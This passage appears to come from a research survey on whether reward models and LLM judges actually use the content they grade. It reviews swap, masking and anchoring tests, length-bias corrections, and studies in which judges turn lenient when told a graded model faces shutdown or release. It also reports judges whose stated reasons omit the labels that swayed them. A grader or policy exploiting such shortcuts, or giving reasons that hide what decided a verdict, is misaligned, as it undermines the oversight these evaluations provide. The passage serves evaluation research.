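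The video judge without fine-tuning followed the prior on 64% of the contradictory pairs, although it had never been trained on the labels. It could favor the same styles as the annotators, or it could favor writers who generally describe emotions more accurately. The benchmark can't distinguish between these explanations.

Yang and colleagues also trained a reward model with separate outputs for content, length and writer, and penalized any correlation between the content output and the other two properties. Used alone, the text version's content output scored 50.5, no better than guessing. This may understate how much the content matters. As Yang and colleagues acknowledge, if some writers are more accurate, the penalty makes the content output ignore a real difference in quality.

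### Tests on text-only graders

Few tests published in 2025 and 2026 remove or swap the response given to a text-only grader. The clearest swap is in *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?* (Walsh and Ivan, 2026), which studied an automated scoring system for a test of personal and professional skills. Students read about a situation, such as two friends disagreeing over a group project, and wrote how they would respond. GPT-5 models extracted features from each answer, and a regression turned the features into a score from 1 to 5.

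Walsh and Ivan took 545 answers to 30 questions and shuffled them so that each answer was paired with the wrong question. The average score fell from 3.11 to 2.38 when the new question tested the same skill, and to 1.69 when it tested a different one. The share of answers with the lowest possible score rose from 3.7% to 13.2% and 35.0%, respectively.

Shuffling has a useful property. Suppose a grader's score were the sum of a prompt prior and a bonus for surface features:

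$$S(x,y) = f(x) + g(y).$$

Every question and every answer appears as often after the shuffle as before, so the fall in the average score from 3.11 to 1.69 must come from how the answers fit the questions. However, the shuffle is a fairly easy test, because the substitute answers were off topic. An answer to another question about the same skill kept about two thirds of its points above the minimum. Walsh and Ivan work for the company that runs the test, and they examined only one system.

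Text datasets often already contain the responses needed for same-prompt swaps. A pointwise grader has no access to the original response, so grading its substitute is the same as grading any other response to that prompt. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski could therefore run their regression on ordinary reward-model scores for HelpSteer. Every model's score for a response rose with the rating of another response to the same prompt, even after the regression accounted for the response's own rating.

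Either a prompt prior or noisy ratings can produce that result. The second response's rating helps correct errors in the first because it also carries information about how good the responses to that prompt are. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski consider a reliability of 0.62 for HelpSteer's raters, meaning that 62% of the variance in one person's ratings reflects real differences in quality. With that reliability and their corrected human share of 0.42, a grader that measured quality perfectly would have coefficients of about 0.75 on the first rating and 0.13 on the second. The second coefficient therefore suggests a fault only if it is well above 0.13.

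Deletion tests on text are even rarer. *Can Large Language Models Be Trusted Paper Reviewers?* (2025) reports a partial one, in which an LLM reviewer was asked whether a paper had a strong research background and addressed an important question. Its answer was essentially the same whether it received the title and abstract, those plus the introduction, or the full paper. This is weak evidence because it covers only one paper and one question that a good abstract might answer.

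### The objection that a missing response is unnatural

Graders rarely or never encounter a missing response in training, so how they score one may not reflect how they normally grade. Deleting the response can therefore make the prompt's influence look smaller or larger than it is. A judge might give 1 to anything blank, so deletion would show no dependence on the prompt even if the prompt heavily influenced its normal scores. Another judge, with nothing else to go on, might rely on the prompt far more than it usually does. Some graders accept empty answers as correct, which is a fault but doesn't show how they treat real ones.

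Small irregularities in the input can change a reward model's behaviour considerably. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski removed only the end-of-text marker from the input to text reward models. The penalty for pairing a response with a random prompt shrank by 1.4 to 3.0 standard deviations in four of the five main models that use such a marker. Because removing one marker can have this effect, the score for a missing response needs to be interpreted cautiously.

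Language models may also replace missing content with material from elsewhere. When the LLM reviewer in the partial deletion test had too little of the paper, it used material from the abstract of another paper in the same batch. Vu and colleagues checked whether their six judges refused to choose when the images were missing or wrong. Only two ever did, at most 8.7% of the time, so the near-chance results came mostly from guesses.

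Removing the response in several ways partly answers the objection. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tried omitting the audio without comment, omitting it and telling the judge that none was available, and replacing it with 30 seconds of silence. All three gave correlations of 0.00 to 0.05 with the quality ratings. This agreement makes it less likely that one odd input produced the result, but all three inputs are still unusual.

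Substituting irrelevant text of the same length keeps the form of the input, but the judge may treat the substitute as evidence. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, varied the source document that a judge receives alongside a response. A plausible but wrong document of the right length raised false complaints from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer.

The same-prompt swap avoids these difficulties because its input is an ordinary grading request, with a real prompt and a real attempt to answer it. However, the test doesn't measure how a grader scores when there is no response, and its power depends on the substitute responses. If they all come from one much worse model, a grader can pass by detecting gross failures or by recognizing that model's style.

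### A flawed benchmark or a flawed grader

Content-blind baselines test whether a predictor can match a benchmark's labels without the content the benchmark is supposed to test, which would be a flaw in the benchmark. Deleting or swapping that content tests whether a grader's scores depend on it, and the grader is flawed if they don't. Either flaw can occur without the other. A judge that carefully checked every description against its video might also score 66 on EmoPrefer, and the score alone wouldn't distinguish it from the logistic regression.

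A benchmark can have this flaw even if its labels are correct. EmoPrefer's annotators may have chosen the more accurate description nearly every time. But if some writers are usually more accurate, a judge can score well just by recognizing the writer, so a good score is no evidence that it used the video.

Text benchmarks for reward models have similar weaknesses. According to *HelpSteer3-Preference*, RewardBench used GPT-4 to choose the better response for some of its harder chat prompts, which favours reward models trained on GPT-4's preferences. *UNMASK* (2026) describes an automatic search for surface features that predict labels. In RewardBench 2, the search found length and formatting cues in the subset that tests whether responses stay on topic. In the safety subset, apologetic refusals predicted the label with 100% precision. The search found no such cues in the subset on precise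 instructions, though its list of candidate features might have missed some.

The search used no reward model, so it can't show that one uses these cues. The refusal cue may not be a defect in the labels, since refusing is sometimes the right response to a dangerous request. The cue becomes a problem when an evaluator takes high accuracy on that subset as proof that a reward model can tell dangerous requests from harmless ones.

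Yang and colleagues recommend building benchmarks in which, for each pair of writers, both win equally often. Guessing the winner from the writers' identities would then do no better than chance. They also recommend matching the descriptions' lengths, collecting opinions from several annotators, and reporting results separately for pairs that contradict the writer prior. These steps would make it harder to score well by recognizing style, but a high score still wouldn't show that the judge had used the video. An evaluator could test that by substituting a video that makes the other description correct and checking whether the verdict changes.

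## Keeping the response and changing what surrounds it

Deletion and swap tests change the response. The reverse test keeps the response fixed and changes the question, the earlier conversation or other text in the grader's input. For example, "Paris" correctly answers a question about the capital of France but not one about the capital of Italy. A grader that gives "Paris" the same score for both questions can't be judging whether it answers them.

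What should happen to the score depends on the change:

| Change to the input | What a good grader's score should do |
|---|---|
| Replace the question with one that the response doesn't answer | Fall |
| Remove the question | Change little if the response makes the question clear |
| Add irrelevant text, such as a false date | Stay the same |
| Add facts that the grader lacked | Change if those facts show that the first score was wrong |

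The last row shows that a change in the score is not always a fault. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) measures how often a judge's safety verdict flips when the experimenters explain an unfamiliar term in the user's request. The explanation doesn't change which verdict is correct, but it can help the judge reach it.

### A missing question and a wrong question

Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, studied reward models that estimate the probability that a solution to a mathematics problem is correct. They sampled 32 solutions to each problem and measured the absolute change in the score when they removed either the question, the first half of the solution's steps, the last half, or all of the steps, leaving only the final answer.

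Removing the question changed the scores of a 1.5-billion-parameter reward model least, and removing all the solution steps changed them most. Cutting the last half of the steps often had a larger effect than cutting the first half. Removing the question also changed the ranking of the solutions least, whether there were 4 or 32. Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models assess whether a solution is coherent more than whether it solves the problem.

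Two further tests complicate that conclusion. The researchers paired solutions with the wrong questions and, separately, replaced the numbers in the questions with random ones. Both changed the scores more than removing the question did. Replacing the numbers had the largest effect, especially on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. A good grader should react this way, because a solution to the original problem is usually wrong once the numbers change.

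The same pattern appears in best-of-n selection. The table shows the average percentage of correct answers on four sets of mathematics problems.

| Reward model | No selection | Full input | No question | First half of steps cut | Last half of steps cut | Wrong question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, scores the whole solution, best of 8 | 24.8 | 35.2 | 32.2 | 32.2 | 32.6 | 24.0 |
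| Llama 3.1 8B, scores each step, best of 8 | 24.8 | 33.0 | 31.1 | 30.8 | 29.7 | 23.2 |
| Skywork 1.5B, scores each step, best of 16 | 64.4 | 66.5 | 66.1 | 65.5 | 64.6 | 65.4 |

The first Llama model kept about 70% of its advantage over no selection without the question, and lost all of it with a wrong question. A grader that ignored the question would have stayed at 35.2 in both cases. A perfect grader would also have lost its advantage with a wrong question, because every solution would be wrong, leaving no reason to prefer any of them. So the two Llama models check solutions against the question. Skywork kept about half of its advantage with a wrong question, which suggests that it relies more on the solution alone, but its original advantage was only 2.1 points.

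A mathematical solution usually repeats the numbers in the problem and states what it is trying to find, so a reward model can probably recover much of a missing question from the solution. Removing the question therefore measures how much it adds to what the response already reveals, while replacing it with a different question measures whether the grader checks the response against the question. This fits the wrong-prompt tests by Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, in which reward models' scores fell sharply when a response was paired with a random prompt.

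### Hiding 90% of the context

Dou, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on chat in *Lost in the Context*. They trained a reward model on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of preferences between chatbot replies, in which the context includes the earlier conversation as well as the latest request. They then hid more and more of the context, starting from the beginning, and measured how often the model picked the reply people had preferred.

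| Context hidden | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 72.0% |
| 50% | 71.9% |
| 90% | 68.5% |
| 97% | 61.8% |

Hiding 90% of the context lowered performance by only 3.52 points. Dou and colleagues take this as evidence that the model had learned a shortcut, scoring mostly from the response.

However, the end of the context stayed visible, and that is usually where the latest request is. The researchers also found that much of the text relevant to judging a reply is near the end. Going from 90% to 97% hidden lowered accuracy by another 6.6 points, almost twice the drop from hiding the first 90%. The result is therefore better evidence that early turns matter little in this dataset than that the reward model doesn't use the question. Even so, with 97% of the context hidden, the model kept more than half of its advantage over the 50% expected from guessing, so much of the information it uses is in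 the replies themselves.

A grader that uses a text properly can also do well with only a small part of it. Kumar and colleagues gave a judge only the source sentences nearest to each claim it was checking, about 11% of the source. The judge found 90.8% of the marked errors, compared with 92.7% when it had the full source. When they removed those sentences and kept the rest, the judge's false complaints nearly tripled. A masking test therefore needs to vary both how much of the text it hides and which part.

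Dou and colleagues also edited some conversations by hand so that a good reply no longer suited the request. In the example they show, the score should have fallen but rose slightly, from 2.87 to 2.95. This is closer to the test that matters, but a few chosen examples can't show how common the fault is.

Their other evidence comes from attention, the weights a transformer uses to combine information from earlier tokens. The final token, which produces the score, gave little weight to the context. Attention can understate the context's influence, because the response's tokens already carry information from it. The researchers nevertheless got better results by training the reward model to attend more to relevant passages. On helpfulness prompts, a policy trained with the new reward model won 38% of comparisons against one trained with a standard reward model and lost 22%.

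### Why training on pairs permits this

As Mao and colleagues pointed out, most response pairs appear in the training data with only one prompt, so a reward model can reach a low Bradley–Terry loss without using the prompt. If the preferred response is longer in 80% of pairs, a model that always picks the longer response is right 80% of the time. Training would penalize this shortcut only if the data also included the same two responses under a prompt that reversed their ranking, and preference datasets rarely contain such cases.

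Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM*, show that more data of the usual kind may not help. Let $S$ be how much better the first response serves the prompt than the second, and let $A$ be the difference in some property unrelated to the prompt, such as formatting. In a simplified version of their argument, the log-odds that raters prefer the first response are

$$\beta S + \gamma A.$$

If $A$ always equals $S$ in the training data, the log-odds become $(\beta+\gamma)S$. The data then determine only the sum of $\beta$ and $\gamma$, so a model that relies entirely on formatting fits as well as one that relies entirely on quality. Real datasets are less extreme, but the more closely formatting and quality are correlated, the harder it is to separate their effects.

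### Training on mismatched pairs

The repair in *RRM* (robust reward model) adds comparisons that include responses to other prompts. For each prompt, the method takes the original two responses and four more from two randomly chosen examples. These six responses form 15 pairs. The original pair keeps its label. In eight pairs, only one response belongs to the prompt, and it is labeled the winner even if raters had rejected it. The remaining six pairs are labeled ties because neither response belongs to the prompt.

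Suppose again that the preferred response is longer in 80% of the original pairs. In the eight mixed pairs, the winners and losers come from the same pool of preferred and rejected responses, so the longer one wins half the time. Across the nine pairs with a winner, a model that always picks the longer response is now right about 53% of the time. The ties also penalize the model for preferring either of two irrelevant responses.

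Liu and colleagues tested the method on a pairwise reward model based on Gemma 2 9B. Its accuracy on RewardBench rose from 80.6% to 84.2%. They then trained one policy with the ordinary reward model and another with the improved one, using direct preference optimization, which adjusts a policy using preference pairs. The policy trained with the improved reward model scored 8.31 on MT-Bench and had a length-controlled win rate of 52.5% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 7.27 and 33.5% for the other policy.

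Length can still help a reward model fit the training data after the pairs are added. A model could check whether each response is on topic and prefer the longer of two on-topic responses. It would get all eight mixed pairs right, treat the six others as ties, and be right on 80% of the original pairs. Liu and colleagues offer a proof that their training data remove the influence of such properties, but this rule fits all the added data and still depends on length. Borrowed responses are also easy to reject because they are usually about another subject. Training on them teaches a model to detect irrelevance, but not necessarily an on-topic response that misses one of the request's conditions.

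### Reconstructing the prompt from the response

In *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) add a measure of how well a response matches its prompt. They reason that if a response addresses the request, it should be possible to work out the request from the response.

They first convert each response into a sparse list of features $u(y)$, taken from the internal activity of Llama 3 8B. A linear decoder then tries to predict $e(x)$, the vector that represents the prompt inside the same model. The prediction error is

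$$s(x,y) = \lVert L\,u(y) + b - e(x)\rVert^2,$$

where the matrix $L$ and vector $b$ are what the decoder learns. A low error means that the response points clearly to its prompt. The training set has 20,000 prompts with four responses each. Responses to one prompt share a subject but differ in style, so the decoder does best by relying on what they share.

To test the decoder, the researchers used GPT-4o-mini to make responses longer or more flattering while keeping their factual content. The decoder's error was lower on the original than on the altered version in 87.7% of cases. This fell to 79.3% when the training data had only one response per prompt, and quadrupling the number of prompts raised it only to 83.3%, so varied responses to each prompt helped more than extra data. The decoder did no better than chance (48.7%) at telling preferred responses from rejected ones, so its error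 can't replace human preferences, but it might counteract shortcuts in them.

Lu and colleagues therefore add it to the Bradley–Terry loss:

$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y^{+}) - r(x,y^{-}) + k\,[\,s(x,y^{+}) - s(x,y^{-})\,]\big).$$

The constant $k$ sets the strength of the effect. To fit the same preferences as before, the reward must become the ordinary reward minus $k\,s(x,y)$, so responses that don't fit their prompts lose points. The table gives RewardBench accuracy for reward models based on Gemma 2, including the researchers' adaptation of RRM to a Bradley–Terry model.

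| Size | Training method | Overall | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | Ordinary | 72.5 | 83.2 | 66.2 |
| 2B | RRM | 75.5 | 68.9 | 79.5 |
| 2B | Prompt reconstruction | 74.5 | 79.1 | 71.6 |
| 9B | Ordinary | 83.2 | 89.7 | 82.9 |
| 9B | RRM | 85.9 | 81.0 | 91.4 |
| 9B | Prompt reconstruction | 86.8 | 88.2 | 89.9 |

Both repairs improved overall accuracy, mostly through gains on reasoning, but both made safety worse. Prompt reconstruction scored higher overall at 9 billion parameters, and RRM scored higher at 2 billion. The loss on safety is understandable because a refusal can be the right response to a dangerous request while containing little information about that request. Lu and colleagues switch off the extra term when the preferred response has a much higher error than the rejected one, but this only partly solves the problem. RRM may lose more on safety because its training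 data label a refusal taken from another prompt as the worse response, even though the same refusal suits many dangerous requests.

Another test used rewritten responses to helpfulness prompts. The ordinary 9-billion-parameter model did no better than chance at choosing a long response that stayed on topic over one that drifted slightly off it. The new model chose the on-topic response 64.2% of the time. But the method can't detect false answers that are on topic, because an answer like "The capital of Italy is Paris" still makes the question easy to reconstruct. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that factual accuracy still has to come from the human preferences.

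### Authorship and date labels

A grader can also depend too much on what surrounds the response. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) added a sentence to the judge's prompt for each response, stating who had written that response or when. They used 100 pairs of explanations from ELI5, a dataset of Reddit answers, and 100 pairs of short stories from LitBench. The judges were GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

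The experimenters then swapped the two date labels while leaving the explanations in the same order, which cancels any general preference for the first position. When the first explanation was labeled 2025 and the second 1950, GPT-4o chose the first in 72% of pairs. With the dates swapped, it chose the first in 42%, so at least 30 of the 100 verdicts must have changed because of the dates.

| Labels compared | Dataset | GPT-4o, shift in points | Gemini 2.5 Flash, shift in points |
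|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 or 1950 | Explanations | 30 | 16 |
| 2025 or 1950 | Stories | 16 | 4 |
| Human or unknown author | Explanations | 7 | 3 |
| Human or unknown author | Stories | 14 | 6 |
| Human author or language model | Explanations | 4 | 6 |
| Human author or language model | Stories | 16 | 22 |

An "expert" label had a larger effect than a "human" label. Against an unknown author, the "expert" label moved GPT-4o's choices on the explanations by 18 points. With only 100 pairs per test, the smallest shifts could be due to chance. The tables also give no results without labels, so they don't show whether the 2025 label helped a response or the 1950 label hurt it.

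A reader who couldn't check either might reasonably trust a recent medical explanation more than one from 1950. The case for relying on the date is weaker for short stories. In both datasets, the labels were also arbitrary, and the judge had the full text.

The judges also gave a short reason for each choice, citing qualities such as clarity and completeness but never the labels. The required format put the choice before the reason, so the judges explained their choices after making them, and the reasons don't record how they decided. An evaluator who relied on these reasons would miss the effect of the labels, but swapping the labels reveals it.

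### Earlier scores

Automated systems often send a response back for revision and then grade it again, sometimes with the earlier score still in the judge's prompt. In systems with several models, comments from other models can affect both the response and its grade. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) separates these two effects. Keeping the response fixed is the simplest way to isolate the effect on the grade.

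Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, kept 20 texts of moderate to good quality the same and changed the prompts given to eight judges. Each judge scored every text from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. In one condition, the prompt contained only the task, the text and the rubric. In another, it also described the text as a revision and gave an attempt number and an earlier score, which was a random number below 4.

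| Judge | Change in average score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.71 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.25 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.23 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.07 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.03 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.01 |

The fall was clear for the first five judges in the table, barely distinguishable from zero for Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.3 70B, and indistinguishable from zero for Llama 3.1 8B. The 192,000 calls make the averages for these texts precise, but 20 texts are too few to show how large the effect would be for others. The practical consequences could be serious, since the share of texts that passed fell by 22 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 14 for GPT-4.1.

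Anchoring usually means that an estimate moves towards a number shown beforehand, but the size of the earlier score did not always matter. On one creative writing task, GPT-4.1's average fell from 5.00 to 4.36 when it was shown an earlier score, and its output probabilities shifted by almost the same amount whether that score was 1.0 or 3.9. Describing the text as a revision was enough to lower the average to 4.80. On a summarization task, higher earlier scores did lead to higher new ones. Kapetanovic and colleagues didn't include a condition with an irrelevant number in the same format, so they can't separate the effect of the score from that of the attempt number and layout.

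The judges may also have been reasonable, since a genuine low score from an earlier judge would be some evidence of a problem, and nothing in the prompt indicated that these scores were random. But a developer who wants an independent second opinion doesn't get one from a judge influenced by earlier scores.

The researchers found the same dependence in a commercial system that classifies messages for compliance. GPT-4.1 reconsidered 222 messages that an earlier model had classified wrongly. It corrected 21.6% of them when it didn't receive the earlier label and 11.3% when it did. For another 219 messages, which the earlier model had classified correctly, the researchers supplied a false earlier label. GPT-4.1 classified 167 of these correctly without a label, but switched to the wrong answer on 17 of those 167 (10.2%) when given the false one.

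Telling the judge to disregard the earlier information worked in the compliance task, where average accuracy stayed at 74.4% with or without the false label. It did not work on a summary that GPT-4.1 scored repeatedly, where the score fell by 0.46 points with the instruction and 0.43 without it. Asking the judge to analyse the summary step by step increased the fall to 0.63. The surest fix is to leave the earlier score out of the prompt.

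### Stated consequences

*Context Over Content* (Gupta, Nair and colleagues, 2026) asked three judges whether each of 1,520 fixed responses, ranging from harmless to openly dangerous, was safe. In three of the four conditions, the prompt also stated one consequence for the model being graded: retraining if scores were low, permanent shutdown if scores were low, or release to millions of users if scores were high.

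The largest change came from a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 grading borderline responses. It normally called 33.1% of them unsafe, but 23.3% when told that high scores would lead to wide release, a fall of 9.8 percentage points. The researchers had expected that warning to make judges stricter. They suggest that training may have made the models lenient whenever a grade seems to have high stakes.

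The average effect was much smaller. Gupta and colleagues report average falls of 2.2 to 3.5 points for the different judges and warnings on two safety benchmarks, but averaging the entries in their full tables gives falls of only 0.3 to 2.6 points. Of the 72 comparisons on those benchmarks, 46 moved towards leniency, 16 moved towards strictness and 10 didn't change. These results support a modest tendency towards leniency with these judges. They don't show that the stakes caused it, because the experiment had no condition with a similar passage that mentioned no consequences.

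The researchers searched DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning for signs that it had considered the consequences and found none in 4,560 judgments. This resembles the lack of any mention of labels, but a count of zero is suspicious because the search terms included "consequence" and "production", which should appear by chance in at least some discussions of dangerous requests. The search may have failed, and even a working keyword search would miss paraphrases.

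### Errors that the response alone can't reveal

A grader can read a whole response and still misjudge it because it lacks other information. Kumar and colleagues describe an assistant that was asked the average cost of adding a second floor to a house and had to answer from three retrieved passages. It replied that the passages didn't contain enough information. A judge that received only this answer found nothing wrong with it in three attempts. When the judge also received the passages, it found that one of them gave a price range per square foot.

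Reading the answer better could not have fixed this, because the same words would be correct if the passages had not mentioned cost. A judge that receives only the answer has to treat both cases alike, so it must be wrong in one of them. Such a judge could still pass every test of whether it uses the response.

Kumar and colleagues measured the size of this limit on 1,100 claims, each with a source document that did or did not support it. They used balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on supported claims and its accuracy on unsupported ones, so guessing scores 0.5. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the documents and between 0.775 and 0.795 with them. The most expensive judge cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest, but even the weakest judge with the documents scored much higher than the best one without them.

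More context did not always help. On a set of factual questions, a judge without the supporting facts wrongly rejected 54% of correct answers when it had both the question and the answer, and 20% when it had only the answer. The researchers suggest that the question led the judge to form its own answer, which was sometimes wrong, and compare the response with that. This explanation is uncertain because the two prompts also differed in wording.

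A reference answer can cause a similar problem when many answers are acceptable. On news summaries, a judge given only the summary wrongly flagged 80% of correct sentences. Giving it the original article reduced this to 31%, but adding a correct reference summary too raised it to 70%, apparently because the judge treated facts missing from the reference as errors. On questions with a single correct answer, adding a reference improved the judge's balanced accuracy by 0.05.

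These failures matter more when another model acts on the judge's comments. In one experiment, language models revised their responses to instructions with checkable constraints, such as a word limit. The original responses met 84% of the constraints. That fell to 70% when the models revised using comments from a judge that was given only the response, but rose to 87% when they were simply told to revise. Comments from a judge that was given the user's request but not the constraints lowered the figure nearly as much. A judge that grades a chatbot without access to the developer's standing instructions lacks similar information.

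## Telling content apart from length and style

A grader can give longer answers higher scores on average without rewarding length itself. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested four recent reward models whose scores rose with length on RewardBench 2, with rank correlations of 0.27 to 0.47. They had a language model lengthen correct mathematics solutions from about 170 words to about 480, and all four reward models became less likely to score the correct solution above a wrong one. In this experiment, the models penalized verbosity despite the positive correlations.

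A simple formula shows how this can happen. Suppose a grader's score is $S = aQ + bL$, where $Q$ is the quality of the content, $L$ is the length, and both have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If $\rho$ is the correlation between quality and length, then

$$\mathrm{Cov}(S,L) = a\rho + b.$$

Only $b$ measures the effect of length on the score when content is held fixed. If $a = 1$ and $\rho = 0.5$, the covariance between score and length is 0.5 for a grader that ignores length, and still 0.2 for one that deducts 0.3 points per standard deviation of length. A covariance of zero would require $b = -0.5$, a substantial penalty on length.

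Researchers have tried to isolate $b$ by fitting a regression to existing verdicts, by rewriting responses, and by training graders to keep length separate from everything else.

### Regressing length out of a win rate

AlpacaEval compares a chat model's responses to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model, GPT-4 Turbo. A GPT-4 Turbo judge gives the probability that the tested model's response is better, and the average is the model's win rate. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, asked what the win rate would be if both models wrote responses of the same length. They fitted this regression to the judge's verdicts:

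$$P(m \text{ wins}) = \sigma\Big(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi_m \tanh\!\Big(\frac{\mathrm{len}(z_m) - \mathrm{len}(z_b)}{d}\Big) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x\Big).$$

Here $z_m$ and $z_b$ are the responses of the tested model and the baseline, and $d$ is the standard deviation of their length differences. The $\theta$ terms are the models' general strengths, $\gamma_x$ is the difficulty of instruction $x$, and the $\psi$ terms let difficulty affect the two models differently. The function $\tanh$ levels off, so each extra paragraph matters less than the last. Setting the length term to zero and averaging over instructions gives the length-controlled win rate. For example, suppose that two models are equally strong on an instruction, that $\phi_m = 1$, and that the tested model's response is longer by $d$. Its predicted chance of winning is 68% with the length term and 50% without it.

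The regression does not measure the content of the responses. It estimates $\phi_m$ from whether a model wins more often on the instructions where its response is longer. If a model's longer responses are also better informed, the regression attributes the benefit of that knowledge to length.

In 2024 the correction made the benchmark much harder to manipulate. GPT-4 Turbo's raw win rate ranged from 22.9% when it was asked to be concise to 64.3% when it was asked to be detailed, but its corrected win rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%. Across 38 models, the benchmark's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98, though this gain could be due to chance (p = 0.07).

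The correction also created a new weakness. Dubois and colleagues cut GPT-4's responses to a few characters, except for those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The raw win rate was 3.7%, but the length-controlled rate was 25.9% because the regression attributed the losses to the responses' short length. A penalty on large values of $\phi_m$ reduced the controlled rate to 12.2%.

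### Rewriting a response twice

An evaluator can ask a language model to change one attribute of a response and nothing else, then grade both versions. This is meant to hold the content fixed, rather than rely on variation already in the data. But language models also fix typos and tidy the prose without being asked. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) addresses this by rewriting the response a second time to restore the original attribute, then comparing the two rewrites.

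Let $R(x,y)$ be the reward, and let $\mathrm{Re}(y,1)$ and $\mathrm{Re}(y,0)$ be rewrites of $y$ with and without the attribute. The estimated effect for one response is

$$\delta = \begin{cases} R\big(x,\mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y,0),1)\big) - R\big(x,\mathrm{Re}(y,0)\big) & \text{if } y \text{ has the attribute,}\\[2pt] R\big(x,\mathrm{Re}(y,1)\big) - R\big(x,\mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y,1),0)\big) & \text{if it does not,}\end{cases}$$

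and the average of $\delta$ over the dataset is the attribute's effect on the reward.

Reber and colleagues tested the method on an attribute that should have no effect, whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typos only to the reviews that did. GPT-4o did the rewriting, and a Llama 3 reward model gave these scores to two of the reviews:

| Review | Original | First rewrite | Second rewrite |
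|---|---|---|---|
| A, with typos | −7.6 (vowel) | −5.6 (consonant) | −5.6 (vowel) |
| B, without typos | −5.2 (consonant) | −5.2 (vowel) | −5.1 (consonant) |

Comparing the two originals gives an effect of $-7.6 - (-5.2) = -2.4$, as if vowels lowered the reward. Comparing each original with its first rewrite gives $-7.6 - (-5.6) = -2.0$ for A and $-5.2 - (-5.2) = 0$ for B, an average of −1.0. The error comes from A, where GPT-4o corrected the typos as well as changing the opening. Comparing the two rewrites gives 0 for A and $-5.2 - (-5.1) = -0.1$ for B, an average of −0.05. Both rewrites of A are free of typos, and both rewrites of B have GPT-4o's change from "girlfriend" to "ex-girlfriend", so neither edit affects this comparison.

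The cancellation depends on two assumptions. One is that the reward is a sum, $g(W,Z) + h(\xi)$, where $W$ is the attribute, $Z$ is everything the rewriter leaves alone and $\xi$ is whatever it changes by accident. The other is that these accidental changes are equally likely in both directions. If $\xi_1$ and $\xi_2$ are the accidental features of the two rewrites, then for a response that has the attribute

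$$\delta = g(1,Z) - g(0,Z) + h(\xi_2) - h(\xi_1),$$

and the last two terms cancel on average.

The second assumption is reasonable for typos but doubtful for length. A rewriter that shortens a response may drop facts, and one that lengthens it may add some. These changes depend on the direction of the rewrite, so they remain in the estimate. Reber and colleagues accept that the wording of the rewrite instruction partly defines the attribute, and they recommend reading the rewrites to check what changed.

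As the researchers increased the proportion of typos, the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero while the other two became more negative. On several leading reward models of 2024, the double rewrite produced much smaller estimates of length's effect than a simple comparison of long and short responses. It also suggested that a model designed to reduce length bias had improved less than it seemed to, and might have started penalizing complexity. Rewriting 25,000 reviews twice cost about $60.

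### A separate output for length

The third approach changes the grader itself. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, gave a reward model two linear heads, one for quality ($r^Q$) and one for length ($r^L$). During training, the sum of the two must predict human preferences. The full loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{BT}}(r^Q + r^L) + \lambda_L\big(|\mathrm{corr}(r^Q,\mathrm{len})| - \mathrm{corr}(r^L,\mathrm{len})\big) + \lambda_O\,|W_Q W_L^{\top}|.$$

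The middle term pushes the quality score's correlation with length towards 0 and the length score's towards 1. The last term pushes the two heads' weights, $W_Q$ and $W_L$, towards perpendicular, so that the heads use different parts of the internal representation. The developer then discards the length head and trains the policy on $r^Q$ alone.

In a 7-billion-parameter model, ODIN lowered the rank correlation between score and length (Kendall's tau), which it was designed to reduce, from 0.42 to 0.01. Accuracy on human preferences fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. Eight students compared responses of similar length and preferred those from policies trained with ODIN to those from policies trained with an ordinary reward model and a length penalty.

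But ODIN's quality head still favored the longer of two responses. It agreed with people on 82.4% of the pairs where they preferred the longer response and 45.4% of the pairs where they preferred the shorter one, compared with 86.8% and 39.3% for the ordinary model. People preferred the longer response in 66% of pairs, so these figures imply that the quality head picked it about 73% of the time, less often than the ordinary model (78%) but more often than people did.

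This is probably because the loss measures correlation across a whole training batch, which mixes many prompts. A reward model can reduce that correlation by lowering the score of every answer to prompts that attract long answers. This doesn't change which of two answers to the same prompt scores higher. Fein and colleagues similarly argue that corrections applied after training often target a correlation pooled over prompts, and so may not improve best-of-n selection.

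### Making scores independent of a feature

An ordinary correlation coefficient can also miss relationships that don't follow a straight line. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, start from a stricter requirement, counterfactual invariance:

$$r(T(z)) = r(T(z')) \quad \text{for all } z, z'.$$

$T(z)$ is the prompt and response as they would have been if a feature such as length had the value $z$. An invariant reward model gives the same score whatever that value is. Checking this directly would require the same response at many lengths, which is difficult to produce. The researchers therefore train for a weaker condition, that scores are statistically independent of length. They sort responses into bins by length and add a penalty to the Bradley–Terry loss:

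$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{BT}} + \lambda\sum_{m,m'}\mathrm{MMD}(P_m,P_{m'}).$$

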